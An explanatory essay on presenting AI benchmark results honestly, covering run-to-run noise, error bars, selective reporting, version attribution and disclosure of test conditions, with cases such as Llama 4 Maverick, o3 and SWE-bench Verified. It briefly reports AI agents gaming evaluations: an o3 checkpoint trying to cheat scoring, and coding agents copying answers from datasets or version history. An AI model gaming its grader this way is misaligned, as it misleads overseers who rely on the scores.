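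Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. They tested three open models with two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the combinations. Scores varied even at temperature zero, where a model should in theory repeat itself exactly. Small differences in how the computers carry out the arithmetic caused this variation.

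The formula fits these data reasonably well. One combination averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4, and its best run beat the average by 2.5 points, against a predicted 2.2. Another averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1, and its best run beat the average by 1.5 points, against a predicted 1.7. These models are fairly small by late-2026 standards, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the spread is not universal, so a developer has to measure it on its own model and machines.

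Averaging all the runs removes the gain from reporting only the best one, and evaluators already do this for tests that cost little to run. The research group Epoch AI says it usually runs GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and averages the results.

### What an error bar covers

An average over many runs can still be misleadingly precise, because the benchmark contains only so many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that might have been asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

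√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 66% to 74%.

That figure includes more than the variation the developer would see by running the same test again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the noise into two parts, one from the model's varying answers to a fixed set of questions and one from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance, which in the example is 2.05² = 4.2. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, they account for 1.0 of it, and the choice of questions accounts for the other 3.2, a standard error of 1.8 points. Averaging ten runs therefore reduces the overall standard error only from 2.05 to 1.82, and no number of further runs can bring it below 1.8 without more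 questions.

A developer that picks its best run can exploit the one-point scatter between runs, but not the 1.8 points that come from the choice of questions, because all its runs use the same questions. A developer that picks among benchmarks, or drops some of the tasks, can exploit both. Developers should therefore state in the card which source of noise the error bars cover. A result of "70% ± 0.3", computed from ten runs, fairly describes the model's performance on these 500 questions but understates the uncertainty about its performance on such questions in general.

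Published error bars are often too narrow even for the uncertainty they are meant to measure. Questions that share a text or topic are not independent, and Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Messing estimating that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too low.

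Buyers mostly want to know whether one model is better than another. A paired comparison, which compares the two models' results task by task, can answer this more precisely with little extra work. Suppose model A solves 70% of 500 tasks and model B solves 72%. If the two scores are treated as separate results, the two-point difference has a standard error of 2.9 points and means very little. But suppose the models agreed on all but 20 tasks, of which B alone solved 15 and A alone solved five. The tasks on which they agreed can't favour either model, so the standard error of the difference falls to 0.9 points, and B's lead is more than twice that. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable when their scores are treated separately, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

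This calculation requires both models' results on every task. A reader who has only two percentages can't do it, and neither can a developer that copies a rival's score from the rival's website. A standard could require developers to publish results for each task where the questions are already public.

Pairing doesn't prevent false winners in tables that compare many models. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, 15 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false winner about 54% of the time. Pairs that share a model aren't independent, so the true figure differs somewhat. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes ways to test many models together.

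### How finance discounts for the number of attempts

Investment researchers have the same problem when they test strategies on past prices. They judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its return in excess of a safe asset's, divided by the variability of that excess return. Suppose a firm tries 20 worthless strategies on five years of data. Each has a true annual Sharpe ratio of zero, but the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.45. According to the table above, the best of the 20 will have an estimated ratio of about 0.84, and a client who sees only that result may well mistake it for skill.

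In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction called the deflated Sharpe ratio. It first calculates the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach by luck, here about 0.84. It then gives the probability that the strategy's true ratio exceeds this threshold, allowing for the length of the record and for returns that aren't normally distributed. The threshold rises with the number of strategies the firm has tried.

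A developer that reports the best of several benchmark scores could subtract the amount it expects is due to luck. If it tried 20 variants of equal ability and their scores had a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be about 1.9 points too high on average. But only the developer knows the number of attempts and the spread of their scores, which are both needed for the correction. Attempts are also hard to count. Twenty checkpoints saved an hour apart are nearly the same model, so counting them as 20 independent attempts could overcorrect.

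For repeated runs of one model, the average score needs no correction. Discounting the score is more useful when the developer has chosen among variants, because an average over all the candidates would not describe the model it released. Even then, the developer can usually avoid discounting by testing the chosen variant again.

### Four candidate rules

One possible rule is to include every run after a fixed trigger, such as the day the developer chooses its release candidate. This leaves engineers free to experiment beforehand. But a developer could test ten checkpoints on all its headline benchmarks before naming the best scorer as the candidate, so that checkpoint's scores would already partly reflect luck.

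The fix is to take the published score only from new runs made after the trigger. Luck in the earlier runs helped the checkpoint win, but it doesn't affect the new ones. The checkpoint may still happen to suit these 500 questions, and new runs on the same questions can't reveal that. This remaining bias is probably small when the candidates are closely related. Wang compared checkpoints on SWE-bench Verified from two training runs with the same starting point, and found that the noise from the questions was about a sixth of the noise from varying answers. The noise from the questions could be much larger between variants with different training.

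Developers could also register their tests in advance by telling an outside body which benchmarks they will run, with what settings, how many times, and what would make a run invalid. After that they couldn't quietly change the plan to suit the results. Reuel and colleagues considered such commitments for their Evaluation Cards but left them to separate registration systems, because a commitment made before a run often leaves no trace in the published report. A developer could still cheat by trying a test privately and registering it only if the result was good. A strict rule would also exclude a useful benchmark that came out a week before the release, so late additions should be allowed if they are labeled. Registration is most valuable for tests so expensive that the developer can afford only one run and so can't average over several.

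A third approach is a public list of every test the developer ran, including those it abandoned, similar to the list of composites in GIPS. Of the four approaches, only this one directly addresses which benchmarks a developer chooses to report. Readers would learn little from test names alone, so each entry needs a score or a reason for not giving one.

Requiring the average instead of the best is the simplest change and the easiest to defend. It deals only with repeated runs, though.

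Since each rule leaves a gap that another can fill, a standard would need most of them together. It might say:

1. The developer records the date on which it chose the candidate.
2. For each benchmark it cites, it reports the average of all valid runs made after that date, with their number and the standard error.
3. It lists every other benchmark on which it ran the candidate, with the score or the reason for abandoning the test.
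4. It states how many variants it had tried on each cited benchmark before that date.
5. It lists every run it excluded, with the reason, and marks the tests that it registered in advance.

### Runs that don't fit neatly

Debugging runs are the most common problem. Suppose an engineer connects a new benchmark and the model scores 12% because the scoring program fails to recognise answers in brackets. That score is not a useful measure of the model's ability, and the rule doesn't cover the run if it came before the trigger. If the bug is found after the trigger, the run belongs on the list of exclusions. Developers may search hard for bugs after a disappointing score but not after a pleasing one, so any correction should apply to every run that the bug affected, including those with good scores.

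Infrastructure failures can make a surprisingly large difference to a score. Suppose a model solves 350 of 500 tasks, and 15 others crash because a server went down. Counting the crashes as failures gives 70%. Leaving them out gives 72.2% (350 of 485), and repeating them would probably give about the same. This 2.2-point gap is larger than the gain from luck in the best of 20 runs. Epoch AI usually clears such errors before it reports a score. That seems right, provided that the developer repeats only the crashed tasks. Restarting the whole benchmark gives the developer another chance at a lucky score and a reason to discard the previous one.

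However, it isn't always clear what counts as a crash. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises experiments in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances of computing resources. The model scored six points higher with the largest allowance than with the smallest. Increasing resources to about three times the specified amount mostly prevented spurious failures, while increasing them further helped the model solve tasks it had previously failed. A program may therefore run out of memory because the allowance was too small or because its code was wasteful. The developer should decide which failures justify a rerun before it sees the scores.

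Sometimes the model gains access to the answers or the grading program. Epoch AI warns that agents with web access can find the original dataset online, and Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) describes coding agents that read a project's version history. This time the developer benefits from not looking, because the cheating raises the score. The rule should require the same search of the logs for every run. If 15 of the 350 solved tasks turn out to be copied, the developer can block that access and rerun those tasks, or count them as unsolved and report 67%. Either way, it should report how many were copied, since a reader may care more about the cheating than about a three-point difference in the score.

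A fault in a benchmark can be a good reason to drop it. Noqta reports that Datacurve, a company launching a rival test, audited SWE-Bench Pro and found that it graded roughly a third of trials wrongly. A developer that dropped the test for this reason should still list its score, because a developer with a poor score would give the same reason.

Dropping a test that has become too easy, such as GPQA Diamond, usually conceals little. But if the developer still runs the test internally and the score falls from 94% to 85%, customers would want to know. The list would include the score until the developer stops running the test, and then a note that it has stopped doing so.

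A model that a company uses only internally never becomes a release candidate, so it never triggers the rule. This matters little for capability claims as long as the company publishes none, since unpublished scores can't mislead customers. Once the company advertises what an unreleased model can do, the case for the rule is as strong as for any product. The trigger should therefore be the choice of a release candidate or the first public claim about the model, whichever comes first. A standard that also aims to inform the public about dangerous abilities would need another trigger, when staff begin using the model for real work.

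### The objection that there are too many runs

Developers test constantly. In an engineering article, Anthropic recommends that teams building AI agents automatically test changes against hundreds of scenarios before shipping them. Over months of development, a large company presumably produces many thousands of scores, most of them for models that no longer exist. Publishing all these scores would be expensive, and few people would read them.

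The rule above requires less than that. For work before the trigger, the developer reports only the number of variants it tested on the benchmarks it later cites. For repeated runs after the trigger, it reports an average, just as hundreds of client accounts are combined into one composite return. That leaves perhaps a few dozen benchmarks per model, which would easily fit in a 300-page card. The individual records could go in a data file, in the kind of machine-readable format that Reuel and colleagues already use to collect results.

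The cost of the runs is a more serious problem. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies that a developer needs about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified, and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement. Their 120 runs used 25.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 213 million per run, so 36 runs would use nearly 8 billion. A frontier company can afford that, but a university perhaps can't. A standard therefore shouldn't set a minimum number of runs. It can let a developer publish the result of a single run, as long as the developer discloses that there was only one, and forbid it to call a one-point lead an improvement on that evidence.

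Some companies will say that a full list of tests reveals their plans. Listing tests on protein design or tax law, for example, would show competitors that a developer is interested in those fields. The developer could give such entries to a checker who keeps them confidential and publish only how many there are, but readers would then have to trust the checker.

The rule might also discourage testing. If every run after the trigger must be published, a cautious manager may decide not to try a benchmark on which the model could look bad. Reporting averages reduces this incentive a little, because one bad run is combined with the others. But an inclusion rule can't remove the incentive to skip a benchmark entirely, because a test nobody runs has no score to include. Only a requirement to run particular tests would do that, and it would need a fixed list, which goes out of date.

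## Which model the published results belong to

A developer that reports every run and averages the scores properly can still mislead customers if it tested a different version of the model than the one it sells. In the weeks around a release, training continues after tests, engineers make the model cheaper to run, and safety staff add filters. Developers can't repeat every test after every change, so a standard has to specify when they may use one version's result for another.

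### When a manager may take a record along

Investment firms face this question whenever people change jobs. Suppose a manager earns 12% a year for ten years, then leaves to start a new firm. Prospective clients will want to know about the 12%, but the colleagues who stayed may have earned much of it.

When a manager changed firms, AIMR's 1993 rules left the performance record with the old firm, on the principle that "performance is the record of the firm, not of the individual". The old firm had to keep the manager's results in its composites. The new firm couldn't combine those results with its own, but it could show them separately if it credited the old firm and described what the manager had done there. As an exception, a firm that had changed only its name or owner kept its record if all the decision makers and substantially all the client assets moved with it and it had the same access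 to research records.

The SEC's staff cared more about who had produced the returns. According to their summary of one case, reprinted by AIMR, Great Lakes Advisors opened in August 1990 and wanted to use its predecessor's results from 1985 onwards. The staff refused to give it any assurance. Great Lakes' share manager had picked the old firm's shares by consensus with two or three other people, and its bond manager had joined nearly four years after the record began.

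The 2020 edition of GIPS is more permissive. According to CFA Institute, a new firm may link a composite's old record to its own if it passes four tests for that composite. Substantially all the decision makers must work at the new firm, the decision-making process must remain substantially intact and independent, the firm must have the records that support the results, and the track record must have no break. A firm that fails only the last test may still show the old results, but separately from the new ones.

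Under GIPS, a firm may not join simulated returns to real ones, but it may include simulated returns in a report as supplemental information if it labels them, explains the method and assumptions, and discloses whether it has deducted the fees a real client would pay.

The GIPS rules are based on people and process because nobody can rerun the past ten years with the new firm in charge, and a year or two of new returns is too noisy to show whether the new firm is as good as the old one. A developer, however, can usually run the same benchmark on the new version within days, so it has less excuse for reusing an old score. Reusing scores makes most sense for tests that are slow or need many human experts.

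### The Maverick that voters saw

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The launch announcement, which Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, said the mid-sized model, Maverick, had "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is a rating scale borrowed from chess.) According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, this score was above GPT-4o's and slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Testers then noticed that the version on the leaderboard wasn't the one people could download.

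In an April 8 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. The customised version had ranked second, but a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put the downloadable one in 32nd place.

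Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described the ranked version as a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LMArena", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. This is a partial defence, since Meta had used the word "experimental" in the announcement. But readers couldn't tell from such a vague word that Meta had tuned the ranked version for the kind of vote that produced the score, or that the version on offer would do far worse.

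Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, LeCun said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to improve the scores. If so, the results published under a single name came from more than one model. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* shows that LeCun was on bad terms with the company's AI organisation by then. Meta had confirmed the LMArena part of the story, but the wider accusation rests mostly on LeCun's word.

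A disclosure rule aimed at this case would have to require, in addition to a label, that Meta print the released model's score next to the experimental one or state that it had none.

### Two models called o3

OpenAI's o3 is a less clear-cut case, because the company presented the first version as a preview and openly changed it before release. In December 2024 ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested the preview on its first puzzle set, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7% within the leaderboard's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize tested o3 again when OpenAI released it the following April, and it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

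ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists five differences between the o3 preview and the released version. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. It could handle images, while the preview worked only with text. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and customers couldn't use as much computing power as the preview had used. The preview's training data had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas OpenAI hadn't trained the released model on it directly. Any of these differences might explain part of the drop, and the retest can't separate their effects.

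The retest also did not establish how well the released model could perform at full effort. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. Counting the other 63 tasks as failures would give a score of about 30%, and counting them as successes would give about 93%, a range that includes both of the preview's scores. The model also tended to finish the easier tasks. ARC Prize published these figures with a warning that they were unrepresentative and kept them off the leaderboard, much as GIPS treats supplemental information.

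FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, produced a similar gap. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said in December that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as *Nobody's Perfect* reports. Epoch AI tested the released model in April and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, more computing, or a different selection of problems (180 for OpenAI, 290 for Epoch). Chance is not a plausible explanation, because a 15-point difference has a standard error of about 3.7 points with those numbers of problems.

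The model had changed too. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the production version to be cheaper and more useful in general. That is a respectable reason to change a model, but it doesn't justify keeping the old score. OpenAI would have avoided much of the confusion by giving the two versions different names. Under a rule modelled on GIPS, it could have kept presenting the December results under the name "o3-preview", but could not have attributed them to o3 on a chart of released models.

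The same weights (the numbers that training produces) can yield very different results depending on the harness, the software around them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize measured it at 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. So the "version" a score belongs to has to include both the weights and the harness.

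### What "substantially the same" could mean

A workable rule might be that a score belongs to the version that produced it, where a version is one set of weights with its safeguards and settings. The developer may use the score for another version only if it names both versions, describes what changed between them, and shows that the change made little difference to the claim being made.

The GIPS provisions don't define "substantially" numerically, but a developer can. Suppose it decides in advance that a difference of up to three percentage points doesn't matter, and runs both versions on the same 500 tasks. The versions get the same result on all but 20 tasks. The old version alone solves 12 of these, and the new one alone solves the other eight. The old version leads by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 0.9, so the 90% confidence interval for the difference is −0.7 to 2.3 points.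 This interval is entirely within the three-point margin, so the versions count as equivalent on these tasks.

The usual test for a difference would be much too easy to pass. If the developer used only 50 tasks, and each version solved one that the other didn't, the scores would be equal and the test would show no significant difference. But the 90% interval would extend roughly 4.7 points either way, well outside the margin, so the result couldn't establish that the versions are the same. An equivalence rule makes the developer responsible for running a test strong enough to establish that. This seems fair, because the developer has both versions and the training records, while outsiders often have only the released model.

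A developer that has run the new version on all 500 tasks might as well publish the new score. Equivalence tests are useful when the original evaluation would take too long to repeat. METR, a non-profit that tests for dangerous autonomy, spent 15 days evaluating o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Afterwards, OpenAI could have compared the old and new versions on a sample of METR's tasks, or on quicker tests of the same abilities.

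Choosing those cheaper tests is the hard part. The copies that Singh and colleagues trained with and without Arena data would have passed as the same model on a test of general knowledge, even though their results on leaderboard-style questions were very different. Because two versions can be equivalent for one kind of claim but not another, a developer needs to show equivalence for each kind. For example, a coding test can't establish that a late round of training left the model's honesty unchanged.

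### Checkpoints, filters and silent updates

OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini discloses that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. METR found that the o3 checkpoint tried to cheat the scoring in roughly 1% of its attempts, and estimated that it could complete, with 50% reliability, tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Under the rule, OpenAI could print both findings as those of an earlier checkpoint, preferably with its date, but couldn't present either as a measurement of the released o3 without further evidence. Carrying over the cheating rate would be especially unsafe, since later training can change it without much effect on ability.

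The card also groups together results from several o3 and o4-mini checkpoints, which OpenAI gave to outside testers over the testing period to look for unsafe responses to images. If an early checkpoint responded unsafely in 10% of conversations and the final one in 4%, with equal numbers of conversations for each, the pooled rate of 7% would describe neither. Pooling would also hide a decline in safety from one checkpoint to the next. Developers should report such results by checkpoint wherever each has enough conversations.

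Developers often test for dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have trained not to refuse, because refusals would hide what the model can do. The helpful-only o3 scored above 20% in every category of a test on creating biological threats, while the launch candidates consistently refused to answer the questions on operational planning. The helpful-only scores measure the model's knowledge, and the refusals show how the launch candidates respond to users. On a separate test of laboratory protocols, only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing scored above the median expert's 42%. Each result needs its version beside it, because readers couldn't interpret any of them if the developer labelled them all "o3".

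Filters are a different problem because they change the product without changing the weights. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected outside testers in June 2026. In the coding tool Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, and testers had to search separate log entries to find out which ones. Through the API, the interface for other software, flagged requests were refused unless the tester had turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Some testers tried to measure Fable alone, while others scored the responses a user would get.

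Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks without filters, and the filters flag 30 tasks, of which it would have solved 24. If the older model answers those 30 and solves 15, the product's score is 391 out of 500, or 78.2%. If the product refuses all 30, its score is 75.2%. If the tester excludes the flagged tasks, the score is 80%, the same as without filters. A capability claim about a product should use whichever of the first two scores matches what customers get by default. The developer can also publish the unfiltered score under the unfiltered model's name.

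Testers can at least search the logs for a visible switch. Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic first planned to limit Fable's help with frontier AI development without telling the user, through methods such as altering the prompt. A tester in that field would have measured a weakened model without knowing it. After strong objections, Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours.

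Developers also update models after release without changing their names. OpenAI warns in the o3 card that its comparison scores for live models such as o1 come from the latest versions and may differ slightly from those it published at launch. That is better than copying old scores, but a reader who finds two scores for o1 still can't tell which version produced each one. Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" in different reports, and only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a dated version. Even a dated name may not be enough, because a model's score can depend on which company serves it, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* points out.

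The GIPS treatment of a broken record works well for such updates. The developer would keep the launch scores under the launch version's identifier, with the date customers stopped getting that version, and start a new column for the update. The new column could stay empty at first. Buyers would then see that nobody has published results for the current version, which is more useful than seeing an old score under a current name.

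A card that covers several models or versions needs similar columns, one for each. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards, and the o3 card covers two models of different sizes. Sharing a card avoids a lot of repetition and does no harm as long as each result is tied to a specific model or version. Sentences about "the models" can hide differences between them. On professional-level hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 59% and o4-mini 41%. A claim about a whole family should therefore hold for the member least likely to meet it. That is the weakest member when the developer claims an ability, and the most capable member when the developer claims that a dangerous ability is absent.

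### Correcting a published card

When an investment firm finds a material error in a GIPS report, it must correct the report and send the new version to its current verifier, and to any current clients and former verifiers who received the faulty one. The firm must also make every reasonable effort to send the correction to current prospective clients who received the faulty report, but CFA Institute doesn't require it to do the same for former prospective clients. The corrected report must disclose the change for at least a year, and for longer if the change still matters to readers.

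A developer can email a correction to its paying customers and put a dated notice at the top of the web page for other readers, since it can't contact them all. ARC Prize posted such a notice on the day OpenAI released o3. It left the December scores in place and explained that the released model was not the one it had tested.

After Anthropic reversed its position on hidden safeguards, it revised the Fable 5 card and listed the changes by section. It updated the description of the safeguards, removed a footnote that no longer applied, and clarified that some concerns about the model's welfare related to the earlier arrangement. This is good practice, but readers still need the old file to see the previous wording, so a standard should require developers to keep superseded versions online.

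OpenAI's o3 card shows how revisions can introduce errors. In April 2026, a year after the release, the company added a section on whether monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. It rightly dated the addition, but the new text names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the model it assessed, while the conclusions concern o3. Presumably someone adapted the section from another card. The web page also gives the card's publication date as March 1, 2024, more than a year before o3 came out. These errors are small, but they affect the facts that connect a result to a model.

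Sometimes a score is wrong because of a mistake in the test. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The change raised Llama 4 Scout's overall index from 36 to 43, and Maverick's from 49 to 50. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original set. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records the changes and links to the old version. Any developer that still displays a score from the first version should label it with that version.

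Changes before publication are harder to see. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the draft OpenAI gave journalists listed GPT-6 Astra at 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the live page at 99.99%. OpenAI replied that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. They probably are, and GIPS doesn't prohibit a firm from correcting a draft. But the public knew of this change only because reporters had the earlier number. The rules on which runs to include should cover the new figure, whether it came from an additional run or from fixing a scoring error.

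A standard would also have to define "material", or developers would have to issue a notice for every error, however small. An error should count as material if it moves a score by more than its stated margin of error, reverses a comparison with another model, changes whether a safety result crosses a threshold, or attributes a result to the wrong version. Developers should then publish the correction everywhere they used the result, including the launch page.

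## What must be disclosed about prompts, tools and computing effort

Even a score for the right version of a model can be hard to interpret, because results depend heavily on how the developer runs the test. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, in one report and 48.8% in another. Both were real results, and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 15-point gap to different testing software.

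A presentation standard therefore has to make developers disclose how they tested.

### The conditions that change a score

The conditions that matter most are the prompt, worked examples, scaffold, tools, reasoning effort, limits on tokens or time, number of attempts, method of combining answers, choice of tasks, grader and cost.

The prompt often affects scores less than one might expect. In GPQA Diamond, the questions and their four answer choices are fixed, so testers can vary little except the instructions and the temperature. Epoch AI compared four popular testing libraries and found slightly different instructions in each, with default temperatures from 0 to 1. When it tried several prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which could be due to chance because the test has only 198 questions.

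Testers sometimes put worked examples before the question. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) collected the published results for the open model OLMo 2 and found that the prompts included eight examples for one mathematics test, four for another and none for MMLU. They often had to check the tests' original papers to find out how the developer had scored the answers.

Scaffolds and tools matter much more, especially when the model has to act and not just answer. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The programming interface can matter too. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the one most testers use.

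Users can control how long many models reason. Anthropic's February 2025 launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, introduced a setting that capped the model's thinking at any number of tokens up to 128,000. A low cap can cut a model off before it answers. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for GPQA Diamond, and some hosting companies that Epoch AI tried had lower limits. In another case, the effort setting was lost between two companies' systems, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance. Developers should therefore report the setting that reached the model, which may not be the one they requested.

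A tester can average the results of several attempts, count a question as solved if any attempt succeeds, take a majority vote, or have another program choose the best answer. Voting can raise a score by a surprising amount. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 60% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer on the rest. If a coin settles ties, a vote of five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote of 64 about 95% of the time. If the model is right on only 40% of attempts, a vote of 64 is right about 5% of the time. On a benchmark with three of the easier questions for every harder one, the model would score 55% on single attempts and about 72% with votes of 64.

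Generating many answers to each question and taking a vote costs more than generating one, and a buyer who pays for a single answer won't get the performance of the vote. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including thinking tokens. At that price, answering all 198 GPQA Diamond questions once, with 10,000 tokens per answer, costs about $30, and answering them 64 times costs about $1,900.

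The grader may be a program that looks for a letter, a set of software tests or a second AI model. The name of the metric isn't always enough to show how a score was calculated. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 on one text when they averaged over tokens and 8.79 when they averaged over words, although the model's predictions were identical.

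### Three developers, one coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified shows how these conditions drift over time. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and kept 500. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check the model's solution. For about a year and a half, nearly every major developer reported a score on it.

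Anthropic changed its testing method with almost every release. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool that encouraged the model to write down its thoughts. Data Phoenix's summary of the release mentions only the first two tools for this benchmark. For Claude 4, Anthropic ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. It apparently kept that set-up for Claude Opus 4.5, averaging over five trials. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged over 25 trials. It returned to five trials for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, at maximum effort.

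OpenAI was more consistent. From o3-mini onwards it used a subset of 477 tasks, and it averaged o3-mini's score over four trials. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5 but has since published a separate methods document with its releases. Google ran Gemini 3 ten times through the public interface, apparently on the full set, with a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting the answer.

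Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging over 25 trials instead of five makes a score more precise but doesn't raise or lower it on average. Turning on reasoning or adding a new tool may well raise it. The table in the Opus 4.6 card put all the scores side by side, although only those for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came from the same method.

When a developer changes its test conditions between models, the reason is usually innocent. For example, a server problem may spoil some of the planned trials shortly before launch, and few people will want to delay the release to repeat them. Whatever the reason, a disclosure rule would require the developer to print the old and new conditions beside the scores and, ideally, to rerun the previous model under the new conditions.

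### What 23 missing tasks do to a score

Developers mostly left tasks out because they couldn't run them. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4.1 announcement that the solutions to 23 of the 500 tasks wouldn't run on its infrastructure. Data Phoenix reports that Anthropic used 489 tasks for a similar reason. The research group Epoch AI uses the 484 tasks it has validated on its own machines, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

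The reasons have nothing to do with the model, but leaving out tasks can still raise the score. Suppose a model solves 350 tasks and would have failed every task that the tester left out:

| Tasks counted | Who counted that many | Score with 350 solved |
|---:|---|---:|
| 500 | Anthropic, from Claude 4 | 70.0% |
| 489 | Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% |
| 484 | Epoch AI | 72.3% |
| 477 | OpenAI | 73.4% |

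The 3.4-point difference between the first and last rows is an upper limit. If the model could solve 16 of OpenAI's 23 missing tasks, about the same share as of the others, it would have solved 334 of the remaining 477, which is again 70.0%. If it could solve all 23, leaving them out would lower its score to 68.6%. Nobody can know the actual effect without running the missing tasks.

OpenAI handled missing tasks well for GPT-4.1. It reported a score of 54.6% on the tasks it had run and added that the score would be 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures. A standard could require both figures. The lower figure is harsh, but it is calculated over the same number of tasks for every developer, and it encourages developers to fix their infrastructure.

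Towards AI reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% without its thinking mode and 70.3% with a scaffold on a subset of 489 problems. If the lower score counts the 11 problems missing from that subset as failures, it corresponds to 63.7% of the 489. The smaller set then explains 1.4 points of the eight-point difference, and the scaffold, with whatever extra computing it used, explains the other 6.6.

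### Why OpenAI retired the benchmark

OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting the benchmark, and advised other developers to do the same. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for fixes for different bugs.

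That share is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, and could score higher only by luck or by knowing what the tests checked for. The best published score was already 80.9%, which means that much of the remaining gap between models was a poor measure of their skill.

Some models had information about what the tests required. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each task, over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the repair when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

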